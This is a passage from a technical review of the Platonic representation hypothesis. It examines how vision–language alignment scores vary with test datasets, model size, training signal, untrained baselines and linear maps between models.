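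None of the three tests distinguishes between the two explanations, because a correct description would help under both. But the model never received the photo, so anything it added came from the caption and its training. The improved neighbours for nasi goreng show that the model has learned what the dish contains, but not that its vector for the bare caption already placed the dish near other food.

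The best evidence for a change inside the model comes from the 2026 paper. The team switched off the model's written reasoning and inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of its answer. Alignment with DINOv2 jumped at this phrase, before the model had described any of the scene. The phrase contains nothing about the photo, so the vectors there must draw on the caption in a way that matches DINOv2 better. Such jumps tended to coincide with unusually long vectors, though. In the main setting, even the best single token aligned much less well than the average of all tokens, so a change of this kind can explain only part of the gain.

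A proper control keeps the generated words and changes the model that processes them, as Wang and colleagues did with Qwen3-14B and the weaker OLMo3-7B. OLMo3's vectors aligned better with DINOv2 on text written by Qwen3 than on its own text, so much of the benefit comes from the words. Their quality also matters. OLMo3 placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario, and when Qwen3 processed OLMo3's texts, alignment rose and then fell as more tokens were averaged. But the regular phases disappeared when either model processed the other's text, so the course of alignment over the tokens does not depend on the words alone. The phases stayed very similar between the closely related Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

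Researchers could remove the cue, give only the descriptions to the original model and to a small text encoder, and compare each one's gain over plain captions. The cue has to be removed because the same model would produce the same vectors if given the same prompt and continuation again. If both gained as much as the prompted model did, the added description would be enough to explain the effect. If the prompted model kept an advantage on identical words, the prompt would also have changed how the model represents them.

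## How results change with the images and texts used for testing

An alignment score depends on the test items as well as on the two models. Two vision models might represent photos of flowers almost identically but satellite images quite differently. Switching to another probe dataset may therefore change the scores, and may also change the ranking of model pairs from most to least alike. Different scores would change the estimate of how strongly vision and language models agree. A different ranking could also affect the capability trend, which is the claim that pairs with a better language model score higher.

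Suppose three pairs of models get these CKA scores:

| | Flowers | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Pair 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Pair 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

All three scores are lower on the satellite images, but the ranking is the same, so the correlation between the two columns is 1. If pairs 2 and 3 swapped ranks on the satellite images, the correlation would drop to 0.5. The flower scores would predict the satellite scores poorly in either case, but without the swap they would predict the ranking correctly.

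### Vision models on 23 datasets

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models (2,016 pairs) on 23 datasets. The datasets include mixed collections of everyday objects, collections of a single kind of thing (flowers, pets, aircraft), medical and satellite images, and textures. For each dataset, the researchers computed linear CKA for every pair of models on at most 10,000 images. They then correlated the scores on each dataset with the scores on every other.

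The mean correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Squaring the mean suggests that scores on one dataset typically account for a little over half of the variation in scores on another. The ranking mostly carries over, with many exceptions. The paper concludes that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer", which is true of the scores but overstates how much the ranking changes.

Similarity scores changed most between datasets for pairs of models with mid-range average similarity, and least for pairs with very high or very low averages. High scores are stable partly because CKA cannot exceed 1, but the pattern became clearer when the team stretched the scale near 1. Most CKA scores reported so far between vision and language models are in the middle range, so they are the most likely to change with the dataset if the pattern also holds across modalities.

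Consistency depended mainly on how the models were trained. It was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest for pairs of a supervised classifier and a model trained on captioned images. Architecture made little difference, and models of similar size were only slightly more consistent than models of different sizes. These groupings overlap, since all the models with the largest training sets were trained on captioned images. The team therefore repeated the analysis with six reference models, a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each type of training. Self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities whichever reference model the team used.

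Ciernik and colleagues suspect that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, which are less useful for other images. They also mention that self-supervised training tasks vary widely, from solving jigsaw puzzles to matching two views of a photo. This variety could raise the correlation by itself, because a group of model pairs whose similarity scores range from 0.2 to 0.9 would keep its order through fairly large changes. If all the pairs score between 0.80 and 0.85, tiny changes can reorder them and give a low correlation. The models trained on captions were all very similar to one another, so their lower consistency may partly reflect this narrow range.

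The type of training remained the main factor when the team switched to RSA or to CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which emphasises close pairs. With the narrow kernel, however, supervised models were more consistent among themselves than models trained on captions. Scores with this kernel also took about 30,000 ImageNet photos to stabilise, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA. The study did not include mutual k-NN or any language models, so its figure of 0.756 does not apply directly to the 2024 result.

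Rankings agreed best among the datasets of mixed everyday objects. Rankings on the aircraft photos, retinal scans and microscope images of tissue agreed poorly with those on almost any other dataset. The ranking on WIT-1024 may therefore be a fair guide to rankings on other varied photo collections but a poor guide to those on specialised images.

In a smaller test, Ciernik and colleagues compared four network designs trained on ImageNet with the same four trained on the scene photos of Places365. Similarities between the scene networks were more consistent across test sets. The team suggests that narrow training data leave fewer ways to solve the task. If so, consistency could be a sign of specialisation rather than of a general picture of the world. But four networks form only six pairs, so each correlation uses only six points.

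### Similarity and performance by type of dataset

The same study tested whether models with similar accuracy have similar representations. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's vectors, then compared the difference in accuracy between each pair of models with the pair's CKA score. If accuracy and representation are related in this way, pairs with larger differences in accuracy should have lower CKA scores.

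The relation between models' accuracy and the similarity of their representations was strong for most collections of a single kind of thing, such as flowers or pets, and for a group of three datasets that includes textures. It was weak for medical and satellite images and varied widely among the mixed collections. It was weakest on ImageNet, where many pairs of models were both accurate and dissimilar. Ciernik and colleagues propose that models can succeed on ImageNet with different features because its photos offer many usable clues, including the background, whereas fewer features distinguish closely related flowers.

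These correlations do not directly test the 2024 claim that strong models resemble one another, because two equally bad models also have a small difference in accuracy. The pairs of models that are accurate but dissimilar on ImageNet are better evidence against the claim. However, 46 of the 64 models were trained on ImageNet or its larger version, and the team acknowledges that these models may have learned features that work well only on ImageNet.

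### Several captions per image, or several images per caption

Koepke and colleagues used CycleReward to test the effect of WIT-1024's one-to-one pairing. CycleReward has 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. They started with one-to-one pairs and gradually added the other captions or images, comparing DINOv2 with the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model.

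A prompt with 12 images appears 12 times in the data, each time with the same text vector. Its nearest neighbours would be its own copies, so the team removed the copies before searching for neighbours. They also describe counting a match whenever the retrieved image and text belong together, even if they are not the exact pair listed in the data. Even so, the score at $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

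Much of this fall would occur even if the two models matched perfectly on which prompts are similar. Suppose one prompt describes a red bicycle. The ten nearest neighbours of one bicycle image could all come from the other 11 images of the same prompt. The language model has only one vector for that prompt, and the search excludes it, so its ten neighbours are all other prompts. The two lists would then have no overlap, so the item would score 0.

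The matching rule may add to the fall in the score. Read literally, the formula in the paper's appendix keeps only the first row for each prompt on the text side, so an image of a neighbouring prompt counts only if it is the first one listed. With 12 images per prompt, this alone would cut the score by a factor of about 12, from 0.119 to 0.010. The main text describes a less strict rule, and the paper does not explain the difference.

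Koepke and colleagues also attribute the fall to the protocol. They computed CKA and RSA on the same vectors, and both stayed nearly constant:

| What the team added | Mutual k-NN, $k=10$ | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per caption | 0.119 to 0.012 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Captions per image | 0.110 to 0.008 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.37–0.40 |

The stable scores suggest that the arrangement of different subjects did not change. They provide little evidence about how images of the same prompt are arranged, because with 1,000 prompts and 12 images each, fewer than one in a thousand pairs of images share a prompt.

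The fixed-radius neighbour score also stayed stable. For this test, the score replaces each neighbour with the prompt or image it belongs to, so several images from one prompt count once. However, its formula excludes only the query's own row, so the query's prompt can count as a shared neighbour if another of its images is nearby. These self-matches could hide a real decline.

The same problem arises in ordinary data. In the full Wikipedia collection, 24.6 percent of images have more than one caption and 7.1 percent of captions have more than one image. The score also fell when Koepke and colleagues selected such cases and increased the number of captions per image, or images per caption, from one to five. They write that one-to-one pairing "favors alignment". This pairing does favour a high score, but the test does not show that the models' representations agree less on many-to-many data.

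### Information found in only one modality

Even with one caption per image, an image and its caption can share more or less information. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of shared information directly, using artificial data, in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*. Each item had two inputs and a label that depended on eight yes-or-no features. At one extreme, both inputs contained all eight. In other versions, some of the eight appeared in only one input. With four such features, for example, the inputs shared the other four, and each had two that the other lacked.

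The team also passed the second input through a nonlinear transformation that changed its form without losing information. They trained separate networks to predict the label from each input, using one layer for the first input and one to ten layers for the transformed input, and computed CKA for the best pair of layers.

The highest alignment any network reached fell as the number of unique features rose. When the inputs shared nearly all their features, deeper networks could undo the transformation and aligned better. With many unique features, extra depth still improved performance but did not reliably improve alignment.

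Alignment and performance were strongly correlated when the two networks shared all the relevant features. The typical correlation fell toward zero as features unique to each network replaced the shared ones, and it was sometimes negative with more than three unique features. This makes sense because a network that uses its unique features predicts the label better but encodes information that the other network never receives.

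Huh and colleagues' weaker version of the hypothesis already allows that the information shared between inputs limits how aligned models can be. The negative correlations are a bigger problem because they mean a better model can be less aligned. But these small networks learned a single label, and the hypothesis concerns models trained on broad data for many purposes.

For a more realistic test, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues reused the 2024 models and Wikipedia pairs. They deleted a percentage of the caption characters and replaced a percentage of the pixels with random noise. The highest alignment fell as the damage increased. Language models' alignment with DINOv2 closely followed their performance at 5 percent damage, but less aligned models performed better at 25 percent, and the relation largely disappeared at 45 percent.

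This is weaker evidence about unique information than the artificial data provide. Deleting letters removes information that the caption shared with the image, but it does not add useful information that only the caption has. Which language models performed best also changed with the amount of damage, and small BLOOM models did best at the higher levels. The team therefore seems to have measured performance on the damaged text, which depends partly on predicting garbled spelling.

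The last test used five existing datasets. The team trained three randomly initialized networks at each of ten depths and correlated each network's performance with its alignment to the best network for another modality.

| Dataset | Task | Range of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| AVMNIST | Identify a digit from its image or its spoken name | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| MUStARD | Detect sarcasm in television clips | 0.01 to 0.53 |
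| UR-FUNNY | Detect humour in talks | −0.38 to 0.35 |
| MOSI | Judge the sentiment of opinion videos | −0.37 to 0.29 |
| MOSEI | Judge the sentiment of online videos | −0.37 to −0.15 |

The contrast between the digits and the other tasks is clear, but the negative values are less certain. With 30 networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.36 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and only 8 of the 24 values in the bottom four rows do.

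The digit result is also nearly inevitable. AVMNIST pairs each image with a recording of the same digit, so the only thing the two are sure to share is the digit, which is also the label. Any two networks that classify well will therefore sort the items into the same ten groups. In sarcasm detection, by contrast, the words and the tone of voice can each contain clues that the other lacks.

### Common and rare words

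Alignment also depends on how common the test items are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* tested this with single English words, whose frequency is easy to estimate. It sorted the words by frequency, took overlapping groups of 500, and computed mutual k-NN with $k=10$ within each group between six text-embedding models and six language models.

The scores ranged from roughly 0.10 to 0.35 and were higher for common words. They fell almost linearly as $1/\sqrt{f}$ increased, where $f$ is the average frequency of the words in a group. The error of an average is likewise proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations, so a word that is four times as common should have half the error. The pattern also held among words that every model reads as a single token, and within single parts of speech.

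These controls leave other differences between common and rare words. Common words include months, numbers and family terms, which have obvious neighbours in the same group of 500. A group of rare words may contain few related ones, so a word's nearest neighbour in each model may be only loosely related to it. Comparing common and rare words that have equally close neighbours would separate the effect of word frequency from the effect of having close neighbours.

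The paper includes this noise in a general formula for a model's vector for an item $X$:

$$f(X)=A\,(Z(X)\odot M)+\eta$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which attributes the item has. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is a tourist attraction and part of a transport network. This list is the signal and is the same for every model. $M$ sets how strongly a model encodes each attribute of the item ($\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry), and $A$ assigns each attribute a direction. Both vary between models, and the paper calls these differences bias. The remaining error, $\eta$, is noise, which should be larger for items rare in training.

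To look for the signal, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each vector as a combination of a few learned features. On COCO and two other collections of captioned photos, these features usually gave higher mutual k-NN scores than the original vectors, especially between images and text. This fits the idea of shared attributes, but only for close neighbours, since the scores fell with $k=100$ in samples of 1,000 items.

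Subtracting each model's average vector, which should remove part of the bias, raised alignment for nearly every pair of models. The average is computed from the test items, so even this correction depends on the dataset.

The formula could explain the capability trend, since models trained on more data should have less noise. It could also explain why scores are lower on unfamiliar material, even if models organise what they know in the same way. But the word experiment compared only text models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. Independent noise alone also cannot explain the low cross-modal scores on WIT-1024, because the same-modality ceilings are much higher.

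### What 1,024 Wikipedia pairs can establish

A sample of 1,024 pairs is large enough to estimate a mutual k-NN score for material of the same kind. Each pair scores between 0 and 1, so if the average is 0.16, the standard deviation cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.16\times0.84}\approx0.37$. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the average would be at most $0.37/\sqrt{1024}\approx0.011$. Another random sample of Wikipedia pairs should therefore give a similar score. Comparisons between language models are likely to be even more precise, because all the models receive the same captions.

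Tests on WIT-1024 can show that vision and language models share neighbours on Wikipedia material, and that the better language models of 2024 shared more neighbours with the vision models. Scores on other material could be higher or lower. For instance, CLIP's image and text encoders agree more closely on COCO than on WIT-1024.

It is still unclear whether the ranking of vision-language pairs would hold on other images and texts. Ciernik and colleagues give some reason to expect that it would hold on other sets of varied photos, but their evidence comes only from vision models. To test this, researchers could apply their method to the 204 vision-language pairs on several captioned datasets, including medical or satellite images. They would need to keep one caption per image and the same ratio of neighbours to items, because changing either could itself change the scores.

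If the ranking held, the evidence for the capability trend would no longer depend on Wikipedia. A change in the ranking would be harder to interpret, because it could come from rare subjects, captions that leave out what the images show, or real differences in how the representations are organised.

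## Whether alignment tracks ability, size or training signal

In the 2024 experiment, the language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models. They also had more parameters, had more and wider layers, and were trained with more computation. Within a family such as LLaMA, all of these grow together, and between families the training data and training recipe change too. The overall trend therefore cannot show which of these factors raises alignment. When alignment is scored by counting shared neighbours, the trend remains after calibration for chance similarity, so chance does not explain it.

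### Trends between and within families

Suppose two families of three models have these scores:

| Model | Ability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, small | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Family A, medium | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Family A, large | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Family B, small | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Family B, medium | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Family B, large | 0.70 | 0.14 |

Across all six models, ability and alignment have a correlation of 0.76, but within each family, alignment falls as ability rises. The overall correlation is positive only because family B is both more able and better aligned, which may be because its developers used better training text.

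Comparing models only within families removes this problem, since the data and recipe stay roughly the same. A regression with family intercepts makes that comparison for all families at once:

$$\text{alignment}_i=a_{\text{family}(i)}+b\cdot\text{ability}_i$$

Each family has its own constant $a$, so the slope $b$ depends only on differences within families. In the example, $b$ is −0.2, but a single line fitted to all six models has a slope of about +0.19.

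Neither method separates ability from size, because larger models in a family are usually more capable. Separating them would require either models of equal width that differ in ability, such as successive checkpoints of one training run, or models of different sizes trained on identical data.

### Size within two recent families

Balestriero and LeCun scored the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families against DINOv2-base, following the 2024 protocol. They used WIT-1024 and 5,000 captioned photos from COCO.

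| Language model | WIT-1024, mutual k-NN | COCO, mutual k-NN | COCO, debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.571 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.108 | 0.089 | 0.538 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.125 | 0.099 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.539 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 | 0.108 | 0.534 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.599 |
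| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 | 0.113 | 0.587 |

The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, and on WIT-1024 it shares about 0.5 more of every ten neighbours with DINOv2. Alignment rises unevenly with size. For other pairs of text models, the team estimated that the choice of test items adds an uncertainty of about ±0.015 to the difference between two scores, so the Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 32 billion parameters are hard to tell apart.

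On COCO, the same increase in size adds less than a tenth of a shared neighbour, and CKA falls slightly. The trend in shared neighbours may be flatter because ten neighbours among 5,000 items make a finer test than ten among 1,024, but that would not explain the fall in CKA, which does not use neighbourhoods. The captions may also contribute. COCO's describe everyday scenes in plain words, while Wikipedia's often name particular places, people and objects. A larger language model knows more about such names, which helps only with captions that include them.

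Model family matters as much as size. Llama-3-8B scores 0.027 higher on WIT-1024 than the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B, while going from 8 to 70 billion parameters within Llama-3 adds only 0.006.

### The trend check on 55 language models

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the 2024 trend predicts the alignment of newer models. They measured the ability of 19 language models from the original study and 36 more recent ones on six benchmarks: HellaSwag, Wikitext (scored by how well a model predicts the text), the ARC science questions, the general-knowledge test MMLU, the logic test LogiQA2 and the school mathematics test GSM8K.

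For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to the 19 older models, predicting mutual k-NN with DINOv2 on WIT-1024 from the benchmark score. They then applied the same line to the newer models and computed

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

where $a_i$ is a newer model's alignment, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar a$ is the average alignment of the newer models. A perfect prediction gives 1. Guessing the average for every model gives 0, and predictions worse than that guess give a negative value. The results are averages over four sizes of DINOv2:

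| Benchmark | 19 older models | 36 recent models | 25 recent base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 |
| ARC | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 |

The last column covers only base models, which have had no later training to follow instructions or reason step by step, so that training cannot be the only reason the line fails. The team's base and post-trained groups total 45 models, so the column does not come from simply splitting the 36.

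A negative $R^2$ shows that the old line predicts badly, but alignment may still be rising. If three newer models have alignments of 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, and the line predicts 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, each prediction is 0.04 too high. Then $R^2=1-0.0048/0.0008=-5$, although alignment rises as steeply as predicted. For the same prediction errors, $R^2$ is also more negative when the newer models have similar alignments, because the denominator is smaller.

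In plots by Koepke and colleagues, recent models stronger than Llama-3-70B, the best of the older set, did not align better with DINOv2, which is the better evidence for a plateau. The team also fitted flexible curves to calibrated RSA and CKA scores, and these flattened among the newer models on every benchmark. CKA had little trend to continue, since the line explained at most 32 percent of the variation even among the older models.

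The choice of benchmark complicates the result. Many recent models score near the top of HellaSwag, so it no longer separates them well, and the positive value of 0.30 comes from only a narrow range of added ability. In the 2024 study, GSM8K scores climbed steeply only among the most aligned models. Alignment plotted against GSM8K score therefore rises quickly at first and then levels off, so a straight line fitted to the early part would predict too much alignment for stronger models even if the 2024 relation still held. Developers can also raise a mathematics score with targeted training that teaches a model nothing about what scenes look like.

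Koepke and colleagues varied only the language side. A fixed vision model could limit alignment, and under the Platonic hypothesis, alignment should rise as both models improve. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but these share one training recipe. Still, higher alignment with DINOv2-base is possible than large language models have reached, since the small text encoder of Balestriero and LeCun scores higher with it than Qwen2.5-72B does.

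### Dimensions that recur across 162 vision models

Comparisons within vision avoid captions altogether. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked which parts of a representation recur from model to model. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 photos of 1,854 kinds of object and computed each model's table of similarities $S$ between photos. They then approximated each table as

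$$S\approx WW^{\top}$$

where $W$ has one row per photo, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that gives every photo a weight. One dimension might give high weights to animals, another to red things.

To compare two models, the team paired their dimensions one to one and measured how similarly the two dimensions in each pair weighted the photos. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to its paired dimensions in all the other models, corrected with shuffled photos so that 0 means chance. The 8,100 dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on one model gave a ceiling of about 0.84.

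Most models had both widely shared and idiosyncratic dimensions. People who looked at the 64 photos with the highest weights on a dimension found no common theme for 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal ones. The universal dimensions mostly grouped photos by the kind of object shown. But the idiosyncratic dimensions contributed as much as the universal ones to a model's own similarity table.

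Mahner and colleagues report that neither model size nor performance explains which dimensions are universal. No single choice of architecture, training objective or training data explains it either.

This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that strong vision models resemble one another more than weak ones do. But the 2024 comparison included dozens of networks trained on small or artificial image collections, whereas Mahner and colleagues mostly used standard models trained on large photo collections. Both results would follow if training on ordinary photos gives a model the shared dimensions, and making the model larger or more capable adds few more.

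### Untrained networks as a baseline

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found high similarity among language models with random weights, which should have little if similarity comes from learning about the world. They gave 14 models from eight families 800 reasoning problems and compared the models' vectors for the last token of each problem.

| Compared on all 800 problems | Untrained models | Trained models |
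|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Shared neighbours, $k=5$ | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang used ordinary linear CKA, which rises with layer width. With 800 items, noise would score about 0.72 for layers 2,048 neurons wide and 0.84 for layers 4,096 neurons wide, so we can learn little about the untrained models from a score of 0.864. If untrained layers spread their vectors over more directions than trained ones do, this bias alone could produce the gap in CKA, but not the gap in shared neighbours, because the chance level for shared neighbours is 0.006 at any width.

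The untrained models therefore resemble one another, probably because they all process the same text. Even a random network tends to give similar vectors to problems with similar wording, so two random networks can place the same problems near each other without having learned what any word means.

That source of similarity is missing when one model processes captions and the other processes photos. Balestriero and LeCun found that an untrained text encoder had an alignment score of 0.010 with an image encoder, exactly the chance level, and that the score rose throughout training. They kept network size fixed, so learning accounts for essentially all the alignment across modalities in their test.

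Mahner and colleagues also found that untrained vision networks scored near zero on universality. But they measured universality relative to trained models, so untrained networks could still resemble one another.

Usama and Chang conclude that learning makes language models' representations less similar, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies. But similarity could fall early in training, as the representations stop reflecting surface wording, and rise again later as the models improve. Comparing untrained models with finished ones would not reveal that later rise.

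Their other main result is that CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones. It was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least 10 solved. Both scores are again inflated, since noise in layers of 4,096 neurons would score about 0.95 with so few items. The same trained models scored only 0.612 on the full set, as expected if small samples raise the score, although the layers compared may also differ. The gap between hard and easy problems is more robust. The two groups are nearly the same size, so their chance levels for noise differ by less than 0.01, and shared neighbours show a similar gap (0.645 against 0.584).

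The pattern reversed on GSM8K, where CKA was 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones. Results for single benchmarks come from at most 200 problems, and CKA is inflated more for the smaller group. If hard problems are the majority in GSM8K and the minority in the science questions, unequal group sizes could explain part of both the reversal and the usual pattern. They cannot explain the result for four base models, whose CKA was 0.962 on 173 problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on 100 that all of them solved, because the easy problems are the smaller group there and their CKA would be inflated more.

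The difficulty result compares different problems for the same models, so it does not directly test the capability trend. Models could agree most on the problems they fail and still agree more with one another as they improve. The result does count against the idea that models are most alike where they represent the world correctly.

### A theorem about training pairs

Balestriero and LeCun propose that the training signal matters more than scale. Their theorem concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn to give similar vectors to two inputs that belong together (a positive pair). A network could do this by giving every input the same vector, so the version they analyse requires the $k$ entries of the vectors to average zero across inputs, have equal variance and be uncorrelated.

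The proof starts from a world with a finite number of states $z$. Each modality $m$ turns a state into an observation $g_m(z)$, such as a photo or a caption. A network $f_m$ for that modality minimises the average of

$$\|f_m(g_m(z))-f_m(g_m(z'))\|^2$$

over positive pairs of states $(z,z')$. If every observation reveals its state completely, a photo or a caption is just a different label for $z$. A vision network and a text network that learn from the same pairs of states then face the same problem under different labels. If that problem has one best solution $h^*$, apart from rotation, both networks find it:

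$$f_m(g_m(z))=Q_m\,h^*(z)$$

where $Q_m$ is a rotation or reflection. The two networks would then agree on all distances, so this is the strong form of convergence, for an idealised case. It depends on these assumptions:

- Each observation determines the state of the world.
- Both modalities pair up the same states equally often.
- Both networks reach the best possible solution.
- That solution is unique apart from rotation.

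The theorem does not include the number of parameters. Larger networks may come closer to the best solution, but two networks trained on different positive pairs generally have different best solutions.

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects to the last assumption. Balestriero and LeCun describe good positive pairs as two observations of one scene, such as two captions of the same photo. In the idealised world, both observations have the same state, so $z=z'$ and the quantity above is zero for every possible network. The objective then cannot favour one arrangement of the scenes over another.

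For three equally common scenes (a dog, a cat and a bus), one network with a single output could give the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another could give 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both are perfect solutions, because each set of values has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and each network gives the same number to two captions of the same scene. But the dog's nearest neighbour is the bus in the first network and the cat in the second.

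The formal theorem avoids this result by allowing pairs of different but related states. It requires enough of these pairs to determine a single solution, which means there must be a gap after the $k$-th eigenvalue of the table that records how often states are paired. In the idealised model, captions of one photo do not supply such pairs. Real captions may, because the team trained on random fragments of them, and a fragment such as "on the beach" fits many scenes. When the team used whole captions instead, the text model matched photos to the right captions, after a fitted rotation, 18.5 percent of the time, down from 24.6 percent.

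Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's assumptions exactly. Their networks use a different constraint to keep the vectors spread out, and they have not proved that the solution is unique under that constraint. The image networks also learned mostly from crops of one photo instead of separate views of a scene. In addition, they note that a caption describes only part of a photo, so it does not determine the state of the world. Li accepts the experiments as evidence about which kinds of pairs work better, but not as evidence of convergence up to a rotation.

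### A small text model against large ones

The team trained three text encoders with 109 million parameters each on the texts of 940 million web images, with three texts per image. The encoders had the same width and saw the same texts and the same number of training samples, so they differed only in their training signal.

| Text model | What it learned to do | Mutual k-NN with DINOv2-base, WIT-1024 |
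|---|---|---|
| 109 million parameters | Match different texts of one image | 0.184 |
| 109 million parameters | Predict the next token | 0.111 |
| 109 million parameters | Match two masked copies of one text | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Predict the next token | 0.154 |

Changing the training task from next-token prediction to matching texts raised the alignment score by 0.073, more than the 0.052 gained between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. On COCO, the encoder trained to match texts scored 0.161, while no language model tested scored above 0.113. It also scored higher than all of them under debiased CKA. After 21.6 million training samples, it scored 0.109, about what the next-token encoder reached after 900 million.

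The 0.184 score is an average over three training runs. A fourth run, with twice the weight on the term that keeps the vectors spread out, scored 0.121. The team chose the weight for the later runs after seeing this result, so they used WIT-1024 both to help choose the weight and to evaluate it. The average of all four runs is 0.168, which is still above Qwen2.5-72B's score.

A more serious limitation is that two of the three texts for each image came from a captioning model that had seen the image. In a smaller test with 33-million-parameter encoders, matching all three texts gave a score of 0.107. When the team replaced the machine-written captions with a paraphrase of the image's original web text, written without access to the image, the score fell to 0.060, only slightly above the 0.055 from matching masked copies of the original text. The next-token encoder read the same machine-written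 captions, so their content alone does not explain its lower score. But the large gain seems to require both texts that describe what is visible and information about which texts belong to the same image.

### What remains of the claim about scale

These results show that high alignment does not require a large or generally capable model. A 109-million-parameter encoder cannot write an essay or solve a mathematics problem, yet it shares more neighbours with DINOv2 than the large language models do. Its training rewards ignoring a caption's wording, whereas a language model needs the wording to predict the next token.

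Scale still has some effect when the training signal stays the same. On Wikipedia captions, alignment generally rises with language model size, though slowly and unevenly. For encoders trained to match texts, more parameters alone did not help. With the texts of 50 million images, the 33-million-parameter encoder scored 0.125 and the 109-million-parameter one 0.116. The larger encoder's score rose from 0.126 to about 0.18 when the team increased the training data from the texts of 200 million images to those of 940 million. However, the team also used more training samples and larger batches, and did not separate these effects.

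This is consistent with the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, who expect more tasks and data to rule out unsuitable representations. Better pairs could do the same more efficiently. There is weaker support for the stronger claim that scaling alone will bring today's language models to the representation that vision models have. The gains from size are small on WIT-1024 and nearly absent on COCO, and the newest models fall below the old trend on reasoning benchmarks. A clearer test would train next-token models of several sizes on identical text and compare them at checkpoints where they predict text equally well. If the larger models still aligned better, size would matter apart from ability.

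## Whether a simple map between models recovers more than the scores show

Mutual k-NN and CKA compare two models without mapping one model's vectors onto the other's. Researchers can also fit such a map. They take items that both models have processed, find the map that best predicts model B's vectors from model A's, and apply it to items they held back. If the mapped vectors are close to B's actual vectors for the new items, the two models share the structure that the map captures.

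The most restrictive map in common use is a rotation, a term that here includes reflections. With A's centered vectors as the rows of $X$ and B's as the rows of $Y$, the best rotation $R$ solves

$$\min_{R}\ \|XR-Y\|_F^2\quad\text{with}\quad R^{\top}R=I$$

Finding the rotation or reflection that best aligns two sets of vectors is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Adding a single scale factor makes the map slightly more flexible. A separate factor for each dimension lets the map stretch the cloud of vectors along some axes and shrink it along others, and a full linear map can do this along any directions.

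CKA and neighbour scores based on cosine similarity don't change when a representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled. A rotation that aligns two models well is therefore another way to measure agreement that those scores already reflect. Only a map that stretches some directions more than others can raise the scores.

### Why freer maps find more agreement

A linear map can usually match even unrelated vectors exactly when there are no more items than dimensions. Testing on held-out items reveals this overfitting, because the map fails on them. But a linear map can also score higher than a rotation by discarding what the models do not share, and this advantage persists on held-out items. Suppose half of the directions in two models agree with a correlation of 0.8 and the other half do not agree at all. A rotation has to keep every direction, so the average cosine similarity between mapped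 and actual vectors is 0.4. A linear map can shrink the second half to zero, which raises the similarity to about 0.57.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, used synthetic data to measure the effect. They built pairs of 64-dimensional representations with a known correlation and fitted each kind of map on 50,000 points. They then measured how well displacements (the differences between two items' vectors) agreed for new points.

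| True correlation | Rotation | Rotation and one scale | One scale per dimension | Full linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.553 | 0.588 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.907 |
| Mean error over nine levels | −0.004 | −0.004 | +0.038 | +0.063 |

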